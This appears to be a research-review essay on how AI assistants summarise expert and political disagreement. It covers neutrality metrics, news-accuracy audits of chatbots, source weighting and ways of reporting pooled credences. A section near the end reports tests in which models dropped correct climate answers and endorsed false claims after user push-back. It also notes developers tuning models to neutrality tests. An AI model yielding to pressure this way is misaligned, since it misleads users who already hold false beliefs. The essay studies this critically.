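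Anthropic's clauses on honesty lean more towards accuracy. Under them, Claude should have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. An assistant could follow both sets of clauses by describing every specialist's view fairly and then giving its own credence, even if it is closer to the dissenter's. This works well only if the assistant interprets trials well, because otherwise it will confidently contradict people who know better.

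The White House order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking means answering factual questions truthfully, giving priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The uncertainty requirement is the closest the order comes to a rule about expert disagreement, and its purpose is accuracy. Ideological neutrality means that models should be nonpartisan tools and not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas". It doesn't require a summary to give space to each side of a dispute.

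The order doesn't rank the two principles. They seem compatible, since telling the truth isn't manipulation, but they could conflict if an official considers a well-supported finding ideological. The order's main example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, so a vendor can more easily guess what would count as left-wing bias than right-wing bias. In its December 2025 guidance on applying the order, the government asks vendors mainly for documentation, such as a usage policy and a model description, and for a way for users to report bad answers.

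AI companies have responded to the order by tuning their models against various tests of neutrality, according to Stray and colleagues. If so, the definitions of neutrality behind those tests may affect what assistants say more than the order's wording does.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues propose their own definition for controversial questions of value. Suppose people on two opposing sides of an issue rate an assistant's responses from 0 to 1, and s₁(y) and s₂(y) are the two sides' average ratings of response y. A response is on the Pareto frontier if no other response would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The maximum equal approval response is the one on that frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

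y* = the response y on the frontier that minimizes |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|.

If the frontier has no gaps and each side has some responses that it likes more than the other side does, the two sides' ratings are equal at exactly one point on it. Moving along the frontier in either direction raises one side's rating and lowers the other's. Equal ratings alone wouldn't be enough, because both sides might equally dislike a refusal to answer.

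To test the definition, the researchers chose 20 issues on which Americans are deeply divided, including abortion, gun control and immigration. They used a standard survey question on each issue to determine which side a participant was on. For each issue, they took ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly for to strongly against, and collected eight responses to each question, 1,600 in all. Five of the eight were the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote the other three, which were one answer for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side and a final sentence acknowledging tradeoffs and reasonable disagreement.

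The 7,434 participants each rated four responses on different issues, without knowing which model had written them. Only about 19 people rated each response, so the study is much more reliable about types of response than about individual ones. These were the average ratings:

| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side | Share of issues on which it was the maximum equal approval response |
|---|---|---|---|
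| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative side's case | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal side's case | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

On all 20 issues, at least one response scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced answer did best overall. Grok's default answers were almost equally popular with the two sides but were on the frontier for only 5% of issues, because a better response was usually available.

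On average, each side rated the balanced answer only 0.06 lower than an answer that argued its own case, and fairness ratings fell by no more than 2%. The drops were much larger on some issues, with approval falling by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on cutting police funding. The balanced answers always gave each side a paragraph, so the researchers attribute these drops to people's dislike of seeing the other side included at all.

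Four of the five models gave default answers that were more popular with liberals than with conservatives, and GPT had the largest gap. On school vouchers and hate speech, however, most models' default answers were more popular with conservatives. Simply asking GPT for a balanced answer raised its rating among conservatives by 0.08 and lowered it among liberals by 0.03, which removed nearly all of the gap. Developers have since released newer models, which may lean differently.

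A gap in approval doesn't show that an answer is wrong. If an answer includes a true statement that one side tends to reject, that side will probably rate it lower. Even answers to policy questions contain such statements. One participant liked an answer about the minimum wage for saying that the policy "can hurt people as well". That is partly a claim about employment, and the economists in Koehler's poll were divided on it.

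### When one side is mistaken about a fact

Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions such as whether people favor carbon taxes, rather than whether the climate is changing. They suggest that other researchers could extend the approach to factual disputes. But the formula uses only people's ratings, so if those stayed the same, the same response would win even if the true answer were different.

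Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.95 that a treatment works, but half the public doubts it. An assistant could write any of these reports (the numbers are invented):

| Report | Approval from believers | Approval from doubters | Credence of a reader who trusts the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt: it works, and the doubts are baseless | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Explanatory: it very probably works, and here is why most specialists reject the doubters' arguments | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
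| Half-and-half: one paragraph for each side | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Contrary: it doesn't work | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

All four are on the frontier, and maximum equal approval selects the half-and-half report, which is false balance justified by readers' approval. A reader who trusts that report has an expected Brier score 0.20 worse than the evidence allows, compared with 0.0025 worse for a reader who trusts the explanatory report.

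The measure also rewards stubbornness. If doubters start giving low ratings to every report that doesn't fully agree with them, the point of equal approval moves towards their position. Believers who approve of fair criticism gain nothing. A company that wants to cast doubt on a finding could persuade enough of the public through advertising, without hiring any experts.

Someone must also decide which groups count as sides. One rule that the researchers discuss divides a population of n people into k positions and guarantees representation to every like-minded group of at least n/k people. Among the five specialists, the dissenter is guaranteed a place if k is 5 but not if k is 4. If the rule is applied to the public and k is 4, it guarantees a place to any belief that a quarter of people share, even if no specialist accepts it. The researchers acknowledge that the rule represents people,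 not ideas. Representing people is reasonable for policy, where their preferences matter in themselves, but how many people believe a treatment fails has little bearing on whether it does.

The researchers anticipate the objection that people can approve of a response that isn't true. They expect people to complain about misleading arguments for the other side and weak ones for their own, which would push responses towards the facts. They accept that nobody has tested this yet. Their expectation seems right for crude errors, since a report that invented a trial would anger anyone who knew the field. But people who believe something false will often find a true correction misleading.

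The study's own results are a reason for doubt. Participants' ratings of whether a response was fair, unbiased and inclusive were so closely correlated with their approval that the researchers treat them all as one attitude, which they call "ideologically-motivated approval". One participant rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". A participant could write that whether they were right or wrong about the facts, and the rating would fall equally in either case.

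They also suspect that most factual disputes are really about which sources to trust and how to interpret them. This is often true of expert disputes too, which makes them harder to settle, but one side's sources may still be better than the other's.

Their best reply is that people need sources they all trust. They want neutrality to keep both sides using the same source, because every other issue will be harder to resolve if each side uses its own. They write that if one side has better arguments, those arguments should persuade. They don't want an assistant that never changes anyone's mind, because it would have to hide the most relevant facts.

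The invented example shows that trust can matter for accuracy too, since a false-balance report that everyone trusts can leave the public better informed than an accurate one that half of them ignore. Suppose the doubters start with a credence of 0.2 and ignore the blunt report because they find it insulting, while the believers accept it. The public's average expected Brier score is then 0.28 worse than the evidence allows. If everyone trusts the half-and-half report, the score is only 0.20 worse.

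The explanatory report could do better than either. If it moves the doubters halfway from 0.2 to 0.9 and the believers accept it fully, the average loss is only 0.08. Whether real doubters would move that far needs testing, and the answer will differ between topics. If approval matters because it helps people learn, researchers should measure what both groups believe after reading, and use approval only where they can't measure belief.

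That calculation covers only one question, so it leaves out some of the value of trust. Doubters who leave for an assistant that flatters them may get worse answers about everything else. The study found that people who approved of a response were also more willing to use the model again, though it measured stated intentions, not later use. On factual questions, keeping doubters' trust is a good reason to describe their arguments without contempt and in terms they would accept. It is a weaker reason to give those arguments half the space, and it doesn't justify reporting 0.5 when the evidence supports 0.95.

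### Slant, coverage and developers' own tests

Other tests of neutrality measure different things, and some handle factual questions better. Stray and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall that measured perceived slant by asking people whether a response favored Democrats or Republicans. A refusal may show no slant without helping anyone. On factual questions, people may see slant in any accurate answer that one party dislikes. If the parties have no position on a treatment, a completely wrong answer about it could also show no slant.

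OvertonScore, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues introduced in 2026 with a study of 1,208 people, measures what proportion of the perspectives in the Overton window a response includes. The window is the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. Adding another perspective never lowers the score, but Stray and colleagues object that long answers are harder to read and that including one group's view may put off another group. The score also ignores how much space each perspective gets. This is an advantage in expert disputes, because an assistant can include a dissenting specialist's view without exaggerating its support. A ten-sentence summary could give her one sentence or five and get the same score. For the same reason, the score can't detect false balance. It also doesn't count a correct view that falls outside the window.

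Anthropic's test uses pairs of prompts that ask for help from opposite political positions. An automated grader checks whether the two answers are similar in depth and quality, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refuses to help. OpenAI's test uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics to check for bias, such as one-sided coverage or the model presenting political opinions as its own. Stray and colleagues complain that developers test only for the American divide between liberals and conservatives, don't use human raters, define terms such as "bias" and "balance" loosely, and disclose too little about their methods. The last complaint is less fair to Anthropic, which published its prompts and grading instructions.

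Paired prompts work well for questions of value but can mislead on questions of fact. Suppose one user asks for the evidence that a treatment works and another asks for the evidence that it doesn't. If nearly all the trials support the treatment, honest answers will be unequal. An assistant could make them equal only by leaving out good evidence on one side or overstating weak evidence on the other.

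A paired test for facts could instead keep the evidence the same and change only who benefits from it. For example, testers could describe the same invented trial twice, changing only which party likes the result. A neutral assistant should find the same strengths and flaws in the trial both times. This would apply OpenAI's rule about Mike's and Maria's proofs to the sides of a dispute. The test checks for procedural fairness, but an assistant that aimed only for accuracy would also pass it.

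### An expert-made standard against false equivalence

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) consider a response to fail at neutrality if it treats claims with strong evidence and claims with weak evidence as equivalent. Most of the researchers work at Forum AI, which builds evaluations of AI systems. They interviewed senior experts from fields such as journalism, law, economics and intelligence analysis, and turned the experts' reasoning into a flowchart for judging how assistants answer questions about the news.

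A grader first identifies the type of prompt, because the experts concluded that a response can be neutral only in relation to what the user asked. If the user asks for an argument for a position, the answer should be one-sided, and a refusal fails. If a question contains a false premise, the assistant must correct it without overcorrecting. If a question is about what people should do, the assistant must present the options in a balanced way without steering the user. Purely factual questions have their own rules. Graders also check whether attribution favors one side. Each rule comes with examples of responses that pass and fail, and the final verdict is only whether the response is approximately neutral.

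Two experts separately graded about 160 responses. Their agreement score was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so they probably disagreed about roughly one response in eight. An automated grader then matched the experts' final verdicts with an F1 score of 0.86, which combines the share of failures the grader catches with the share of flagged responses that are real failures. So people can apply the standard fairly consistently, and a model can mostly reproduce their verdicts. The experts agreed less about which way a biased response leaned, scoring 0.65, just below the researchers' target of 0.67.

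Consistent grading doesn't make the standard correct. Identifying a false equivalence requires knowing which claims have strong evidence, and experts disagree about that on contested empirical questions. The standard used by Goldfarb and colleagues should therefore work best where the evidence is lopsided, as with human-caused climate change, and worst for disputes like the one over the minimum wage. They planned a separate grader for factual accuracy but hadn't finished validating it.

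They did finish a grader for source quality, which is relevant to OpenAI's phrase "reliable sources". It sorts each citation into one of six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial, and flags state-controlled outlets. With the experts' guidance, it agreed closely with experts about which sources were bad, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance. Two AI coding agents that wrote their own rules scored 0.03 and 0.30. The researchers conclude that capability alone can't replace expert guidance. But "bad" partly meant belonging to categories that the experts had defined and the agents had never seen, so unfamiliar definitions, rather than poor judgment, may explain some of the gap. The type of source is also only a rough guide to whether a claim is true, since a company-funded study in a scholarly journal would count as scholarly.

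Goldfarb and colleagues argue that developers can't credibly grade their own models, much as companies can't audit their own accounts. Outside evaluators have interests too. Forum AI's framework, for example, includes tasks tailored to particular customers. The researchers acknowledge that expert consensus isn't objective truth and that another equally qualified panel might have set different standards.

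The researchers' way of handling disagreement has the same problem that assistants face. When reasonable experts differ deeply about whether a response is neutral, a larger group considers the case and takes a majority vote if it can't agree either. The grader then learns only the verdict, not how close the vote was. The researchers plan to label such cases as ambiguous in future to test whether a model recognizes when certainty is unwarranted.

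## How AI assistants report disagreement, and what readers take from it

Researchers who test real answers mostly find failures of descriptive accuracy. Assistants credit views to the wrong people, present opinions as facts and leave out qualifications. Failures of procedural fairness are harder to count, because researchers first have to decide what a fair share is for each view. Expected accuracy on contested questions is the hardest of the three to measure, since nobody can yet mark the answers right or wrong. The closest substitute is to test assistants on settled questions and see whether they keep a correct answer when a user objects.

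Many of the tested models are also out of date. Results from 2024 and 2025 are good evidence of which errors to look for, but weak evidence of how often current assistants make them.

### Who said what in answers about the news

One of the largest tests is the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The EBU, or European Broadcasting Union, is an association of public broadcasters, and 22 broadcasters from 18 countries took part. In May and June 2025 they put more than 3,000 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. The main figures come from 2,709 answers to a shared set of 30 questions. Journalists at each broadcaster marked the answers for several kinds of problem:

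| Significant problem | Share of answers (%) | Lowest and highest share at any broadcaster (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 45 | 26 to 67 |
| Sourcing | 31 | 14 to 51 |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20 | 8 to 40 |
| Missing context | 14 | 4 to 24 |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6 | 1 to 17 |
| Opinions added to a broadcaster's reporting | 6 | 2 to 15 |

Sourcing problems include missing sources and links that don't support the claim they follow. Gemini accounted for more than half of them, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would be about 18%. Every question began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible. The researchers suspect that this request led Gemini to name the broadcaster without using its material, so ordinary questions might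 produce fewer false attributions.

Such errors can change how many sources seem to hold a view. Asked about bird flu, Gemini cited an "expert consensus from the BBC News and other health authorities", although the BBC only reports what health experts think. Asked whether Hungary's Viktor Orbán is a dictator, it listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among his critics. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with a finding about forest fires that came from a researcher at Imperial College London. If a newspaper quoted the dissenter among the five specialists, and an assistant credited her view to the newspaper as well, a reader might see a split of 4 to 2 instead of 4 to 1.

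Perplexity wrongly claimed that, according to the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB, Elon Musk had not given a Nazi salute. It had found nothing on the website about the question. An assistant that treats a lack of coverage as a denial can report a side of a dispute that no source has taken.

Presenting opinion as fact was rarer. In one answer, Copilot stated as fact a politician's view, taken from an interview, that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. In another, it presented the White House's explanation of its tariff calculations as true, although several economists had rejected that explanation. Hagar and colleagues found the same kind of error in answers about TikTok, and the broadcasters' study estimates how common such errors were.

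That estimate depends heavily on the questions, many of which were simple. Journalists found significant problems, not counting sourcing, in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The figure was 38% for "Is climate change getting better?" and 40% for the question about Orbán, which depends partly on what "dictator" means. An assistant that answers mostly contested questions would probably do worse than the averages in the table.

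Chance is unlikely to explain the differences between broadcasters. Each one marked only about 120 of the shared answers, but if the true rate were 6% everywhere, a broadcaster would almost never find that 17% of its answers presented opinion as fact. Assistants may have done worse in some languages, or some journalists may have marked more strictly. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because they want more control over how assistants use their work.

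The BBC's own figures suggest rapid improvement. It ran a similar test in December 2024, and between that test and the second, the share of answers in its sample with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The share that presented opinion as fact fell from 12% to 3%. The comparison covers only 362 answers in the first test and 237 in the second, and the method changed slightly in between. Developers have since released newer models, so neither test is a good guide to how assistants perform at the end of 2026.

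### Missing views and missing numbers

An answer can mislead by leaving things out, even if every statement in it is true. In the broadcasters' study, 14% of answers had a significant problem of this kind. The share was 23% for Copilot, which wrote the shortest answers, and about 10% for each of the other assistants.

When asked what China exports, Copilot cited an article about a radio debate but described only one of the two opposing views. This was unfair by nearly any definition, and it also misrepresented the article.

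In another case, ChatGPT wrongly wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analyzed in 2024, or 11%. The scientists had recorded 219 disasters but had enough information to investigate only 29, and they found that climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. ChatGPT counted the 190 disasters that nobody had investigated as evidence against an effect. An assistant would make the same mistake if it wrote that four out of a hundred specialists think a treatment works, when only five had given an opinion and four of those five thought it works.

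AI assistants can also leave out probabilities. After an earthquake in Myanmar, a US Geological Survey model gave a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Gemini reported only that the agency estimated the death toll "could exceed 10,000". A reader can't tell from "could" whether the probability is 35% or 95%. Perplexity gave the range but didn't explain that it was an early estimate rather than a count of the dead.

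These numerical errors are failures of descriptive accuracy. A checker who knows nothing about climate or earthquakes could catch them by comparing the answer with the original source.

### What persuades a model when sources conflict

An assistant that finds conflicting pages has to decide how much to trust each one. An early study of this is *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), by Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein. They collected real web pages that gave opposite answers to disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and examined which features of a page made models adopt its answer. The models relied heavily on a page's relevance to the question and largely ignored features that people value, such as scientific references and a neutral tone.

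Ignoring references and neutral tone lowers expected accuracy only if these features help predict which page is right. References probably help a little, but anyone can add them to a bad page, and a neutral tone is even easier to imitate. Relevance is no better a guide, since a company can write a page that closely matches the question.

Those models are now old. The experiments on repeated and divided sources described earlier tested newer models, which varied widely in how much repetition swayed them. Even the order and grouping of text could matter. There is also newer evidence about which sources models cite.

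Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, put 3,135 prompts about politics and current events to four models that were available in May 2026. Almost half the prompts came from real online discussions, and all the models could search the web. AI judges then marked about 12,500 answers, using standards that experts had written. For neutrality, they used the flowchart that Goldfarb and colleagues describe. These were the results:

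| Model | Neutral answers (%) | Answers with no false claim (%) | Average source quality (0 to 100) | Claims that were false (%) | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0 | 75.4 | 78.8 | 3.07 | 11.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2 | 58.9 | 81.5 | 4.30 | 17.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8 | 91.1 | 74.3 | 0.85 | 13.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1 | 57.1 | 73.7 | 3.62 | 19.0 |

Claude cited the best sources on average, yet about four in ten of its answers contained a false claim. One reason may be that the source score measures only the type of source and whether a state controls it, not whether the source supports the claim. Citing sources that didn't support the claim was a common failure in the broadcasters' study.

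GPT-5.5 made by far the fewest false claims but still failed the neutrality test on a quarter of its answers. Among failed answers with a clear political lean, most from the first three models in the table leaned left, and most from Grok leaned right. Failing the test doesn't always mean that an assistant was unfair to one side, because answers also fail if they treat strong and weak evidence as equal.

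Scoring assistants by the share of their answers with no false claims penalizes long answers. If 2% of claims are false and the errors are independent, an answer with five claims has a 90% chance of containing no false claims, but an answer with twenty has only a 67% chance. Grok made false claims at a lower rate than Claude, but more of its answers contained at least one, probably because it made more claims per answer. An assistant that explains the evidence on both sides of a dispute will usually make more claims than one that gives only a verdict, so developers who tried to maximize this score might discourage fuller summaries.

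The factual score is of little use for judging how an assistant handles contested questions. The experts marked a claim true unless evidence clearly contradicted it, even if there was legitimate disagreement. "The treatment works" would therefore be marked true even though one specialist in five rejects it. The standard is sensible for catching invented facts, but an assistant could score 100% while presenting every disputed claim as settled.

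Even with this lenient standard, experts often disagreed about what counted as false, with an agreement score of 0.39, compared with 0.72 for neutrality. Most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, the experts could reasonably differ over a claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. That claim is about how many parties hold a view, which a summary of expert opinion has to get right. Dellsén's point that "consensus" has no single correct threshold also applies to "most", at least when nobody has done a full count.

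The judges make mistakes. The factuality judge tended to reject claims that the experts had accepted, but a senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these cases and found that the judge was right or had a defensible objection in 60% of them. The judge also ran partly on GPT-5.5, the model that ranked first on factual accuracy. Although it could look things up online, it may have shared some of GPT-5.5's errors and failed to catch them.

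### Findings that grow in the summary

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, looking for conclusions broader than those in the research. A summary might, for example, change "the treatment lowered mortality among the trial's patients" to "the treatment lowers mortality". ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, and most models overgeneralized even when told to be accurate. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

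Overgeneralization is a failure of descriptive accuracy, and it can create a dispute where there is none. Suppose one specialist says a treatment works in patients under 60 and another says it doesn't work in patients over 80. They may agree completely, but a summary that drops the ages will present them as opponents. Giving each of them fair space will then make the mistake more convincing.

Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to overgeneralize more than older ones, so progress alone may not solve the problem. But all ten models are now old, and the percentages shouldn't be applied to current assistants.

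### Minority positions in long lists of opinions

A dissenter is harder to find among hundreds of specialists than among five. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests how 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, summarize large collections of opinions. The opinions came from the American public, not experts, and many concerned policy.

The researchers collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions and had five models summarize them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary on several points, including how well it represented that opinion. The researchers trained a small scoring model on these ratings and used it to evaluate summaries by all 18 models.

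To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. On tariff policy, the summaries were worse at representing people who said yes than at representing everyone else, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Given how the researchers scaled the ratings, 0.08 equals about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale participants used. On how AI is changing people's lives, the gap was about 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale.

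The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, whatever their holders thought about them. With this method, the average gaps were 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed almost no gap, so the small size of the minority groups doesn't explain the result. However, the scoring model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at only 0.48, so some of the gap might exist because the model failed to recognize unusual opinions that the summaries did include.

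The gap may be fair, because giving views due weight means leaving out very rare ones. One of the unusual opinions was about using AI to help make kombucha, and a policymaker probably doesn't need to hear it. Leaving out a rare opinion is riskier when it comes from an expert, because a lone dissenter may have new evidence.

Participants who considered themselves a minority often wrote tentatively, saying, for example, that they weren't sure whether tariffs would do good or harm. The researchers think this made their opinions easier to overlook. If the same happens with experts, an assistant might leave out a specialist whose credence is 0.6 and keep a confident dissenter at 0.1. The summary would then make the field look more polarized than it is, even though it included the minority.

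The researchers found no meaningful effect from the order of the opinions, which agrees with the study of political news by Huang, Maab and Yamagishi. Summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100 but not beyond that, so the models made little use of the extra opinions. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may handle long lists better.

### When the user objects

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published tests of up to 33 leading models on climate questions. *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a UN News story on Global Issues, reports that the best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions correctly. The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting fabricated evidence.

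Das (2026) reported in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that all 15 models gave way under pressure from users, and some ended up endorsing false claims, such as that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. Of the answers that changed, about eight in ten did so at the first objection.

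Simple disagreement is weak evidence. Suppose an assistant has a credence of 0.95 in an answer, and a user who is right about such questions 60% of the time disagrees. If the user's judgment is independent of the assistant's, the odds fall from 19:1 to about 12.7:1, and the credence from 0.95 to 0.93. The user would have to be right more than 95% of the time for the objection alone to justify changing the answer. An assistant that changes its answer at once therefore fails on expected accuracy. If the question was what climate scientists believe, it also fails on descriptive accuracy, since a user's objection doesn't change their beliefs.

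Claimed expertise and new evidence are harder to judge. An assistant should take a real trial seriously even if it hears about the trial from a user, but it can't always tell whether the trial is real. One more study should rarely make much difference to a well-established fact, but a large new trial could reasonably change an assistant's estimate of whether the five specialists' treatment works. If the assistant can't find the trial, it can give its estimate without it and explain how much the estimate would change if the trial were real.

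A test that challenges only correct answers can't show the benefit of changing an answer, which is that an assistant can correct its mistakes when users object to them. Suppose an assistant is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and a user objects to every answer. If it changes a third of its right answers and two thirds of its wrong ones, its accuracy falls from 90% to 67%. The answers it keeps are right 95% of the time, but its new answers are right only 18% of the time, so a user who talks it out of an answer would do better to believe the original.

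An assistant that gives way when users object also treats readers unequally. Users who accept the scientific view have no reason to object and keep the correct answer, while doubters who object may receive support for a mistake. People who already have false beliefs would then get the worst information. Accuracy also depended on the language of the question, averaging 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, and 78.3% in Swahili.

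The main causes of climate change are settled, so these results may not carry over exactly to contested questions. When experts disagree, an assistant should start with less confidence, so it has more reason to change its answer when a user objects. That makes a tendency to please users harder to distinguish from reasonable open-mindedness. Researchers could test for this tendency by having one user object that a treatment works and another object that it doesn't, with equally weak reasons. Neither objection should change the assistant's confidence much.

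In the climate tests, the strongest models were right only 71% to 77% of the time at judging whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim. When asked whether the joint effect of two climate policies would be larger than, smaller than or equal to the sum of their separate effects, the models averaged 33.8%, about what someone would get by guessing among the three answers. An assistant with those scores shouldn't overrule specialists based on its own reading of the evidence.

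### What readers can tell from an answer

Readers would have to open the sources to notice most of these errors, and many may see no reason to. The EBU and BBC cite a survey in which just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarize information accurately. They also cite American research in which 24% of people who get news from chatbots found it easy to tell what was true. The two surveys used different questions in different countries, so their results don't contradict each other.

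A confident style can make an answer seem more reliable than it is. Assistants refused only 17 of the broadcasters' 3,113 questions, and journalists complained that the assistants rarely admitted when something was unknown. One BBC journalist wrote that Gemini had filled a gap with explanation where a good reporter would have stated the limits of what was known. For a disputed treatment, the same style could leave a reader unable to tell whether the evidence supports a probability of 0.62 or 0.95.

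Long lists of links can also make readers overconfident. In an answer about the Myanmar earthquake, Perplexity listed 19 links but referred to only three of them. Another answer, about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, had nine links, including articles about first-class train seats and an outbreak of mumps. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle called references that don't support the claims "ceremonial citations". A reader who counts each link as independent evidence would be even more overconfident than one who counts copies of the same report, because a copy at least contains the claim.

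Readers also can't see the answers other people get. When the broadcasters asked whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT's answer to Radio-Canada was that he was mainly targeting Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity's answer to Belgium's VRT was that he was mainly targeting the European Union. The EBU and BBC present this as a case of different facts for different users, but it is weak evidence of that because the answers came from different assistants. Still, if assistants do adapt answers to where a reader lives, each reader may mistake a local emphasis for a full account.

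The surveys measured trust, not what people believe about a dispute after reading a summary of it. Koehler's experiments came closer to measuring those beliefs, and his participants underestimated agreement among experts even when shown the exact percentages. An AI summary that gives each side a paragraph and leaves out the percentages would probably mislead readers at least as much.

Developers can't reliably use another model to predict how readers will respond. In the study of deliberations, the researchers gave general-purpose models the same rating tasks as the human participants. The correlation between the models' ratings and people's never exceeded 0.4, and it was lower for many models. The scoring model trained on human ratings did better, but it needed thousands of them. The general-purpose models were from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may come closer, but testing that would require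 comparing them with real readers.

Errors can also harm the people whose views an assistant misreports. In UK research that the EBU and BBC cite, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. If readers react the same way to experts, an assistant that overstates a specialist's conclusion could lead them to give her actual opinion less weight than her record deserves when they later see it.

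## Ways of writing the report: counts, ranges, arguments and a single estimate

Even an assistant that weights the experts well has to fit the result into a few sentences, and its choice of what to include can mislead readers as badly as poor weights would.

### One dispute in five forms

Here is the dispute over the treatment written in five ways, with invented details about the trials:

- Count: "Four of the five specialists say the treatment lowers mortality, and one says it doesn't."
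- Range: "The specialists put the chance that the treatment lowers mortality at anywhere from 10% to 80%."
- Best arguments: "Supporters point out that fewer treated patients died in all three trials. The critic replies that the largest trial stopped early, which tends to exaggerate benefits."
- Single estimate: "The treatment has about a 75% chance of lowering mortality."
- Layers: "Four of the five specialists say the treatment lowers mortality, and one says it doesn't. Together, their opinions support a probability of about 75%. This gives them equal weight, because none has a better record than the others, and assumes that they share some of their evidence. The figure would be 62% if they had all relied on the same trials and 91% if each had separate evidence. The critic's main objection is that the largest trial stopped early."

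The 75% is the pooled result if the specialists started from even odds and their errors have a correlation of 0.3.

The count leaves out how sure the specialists are. A split of 4 to 1 is compatible with any average credence between 0.4 and 0.9, so a reader can't infer an 80% chance from "four of the five". The average is near 0.4 if four specialists barely lean towards "yes" and the fifth is almost certain of "no". It is near 0.9 if the four are almost certain of "yes" and the fifth barely leans towards "no".

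The range shows how strongly the dissenter disagrees, but not how many specialists hold each view. It would be the same if four specialists said 10% and one said 80%. Readers used to margins of error may also assume that the answer is probably near the middle, at 45%, although four of the five specialists think the treatment is more likely to work than not.

If the report gives the arguments, readers can think about the dispute for themselves and look up the trials. But they don't learn how many experts hold each view, and someone who can't judge how much it matters that a trial stopped early may side with whichever argument sounds better.

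The single estimate is the easiest to act on, but it hides the disagreement. If all five specialists had read the same trials and said 75%, the sentence would be the same. Some readers will also think 75% means that the treatment saves 75 patients in 100, when it is the chance that the treatment lowers mortality at all.

The layered report avoids most of these problems, but it is much longer than the others and works only if people read past the first sentence.

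### Imprecise pooling

An assistant can also use imprecise pooling, which keeps a set of probabilities instead of reducing the specialists' credences to one number. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two versions. The simpler one keeps only the experts' own credences, here 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8. The other keeps the whole range from 0.1 to 0.8, which contains exactly the results that linear pooling could produce with different weights. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that when experts disagree, no compromise is uniquely rational, so a group should suspend judgement between all the possible compromises until it has inquired further.

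The range never goes beyond the experts' own credences, and it gives the same result whether new evidence arrives before or after pooling. If a new trial favours "yes" by 4 to 1, the range moves from 0.1–0.8 to 0.31–0.94 in either order. No single pooled number has both properties unless the rule just copies one expert.

Ranges can also show when the weights don't change the conclusion. If the new trial favoured "yes" by 20 to 1, the range would be 0.69 to 0.99, so the treatment would probably work under every weighting. The assistant could then write that without settling how much to trust the dissenter.

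However, readers may wrongly assume that the range must contain the figure the evidence supports. If the five specialists had separate evidence and started from even odds, that figure is 0.91, which is outside the range. The range also measures disagreement rather than ignorance, so it would shrink to a single point if five specialists who knew nothing about the treatment all said 0.5.

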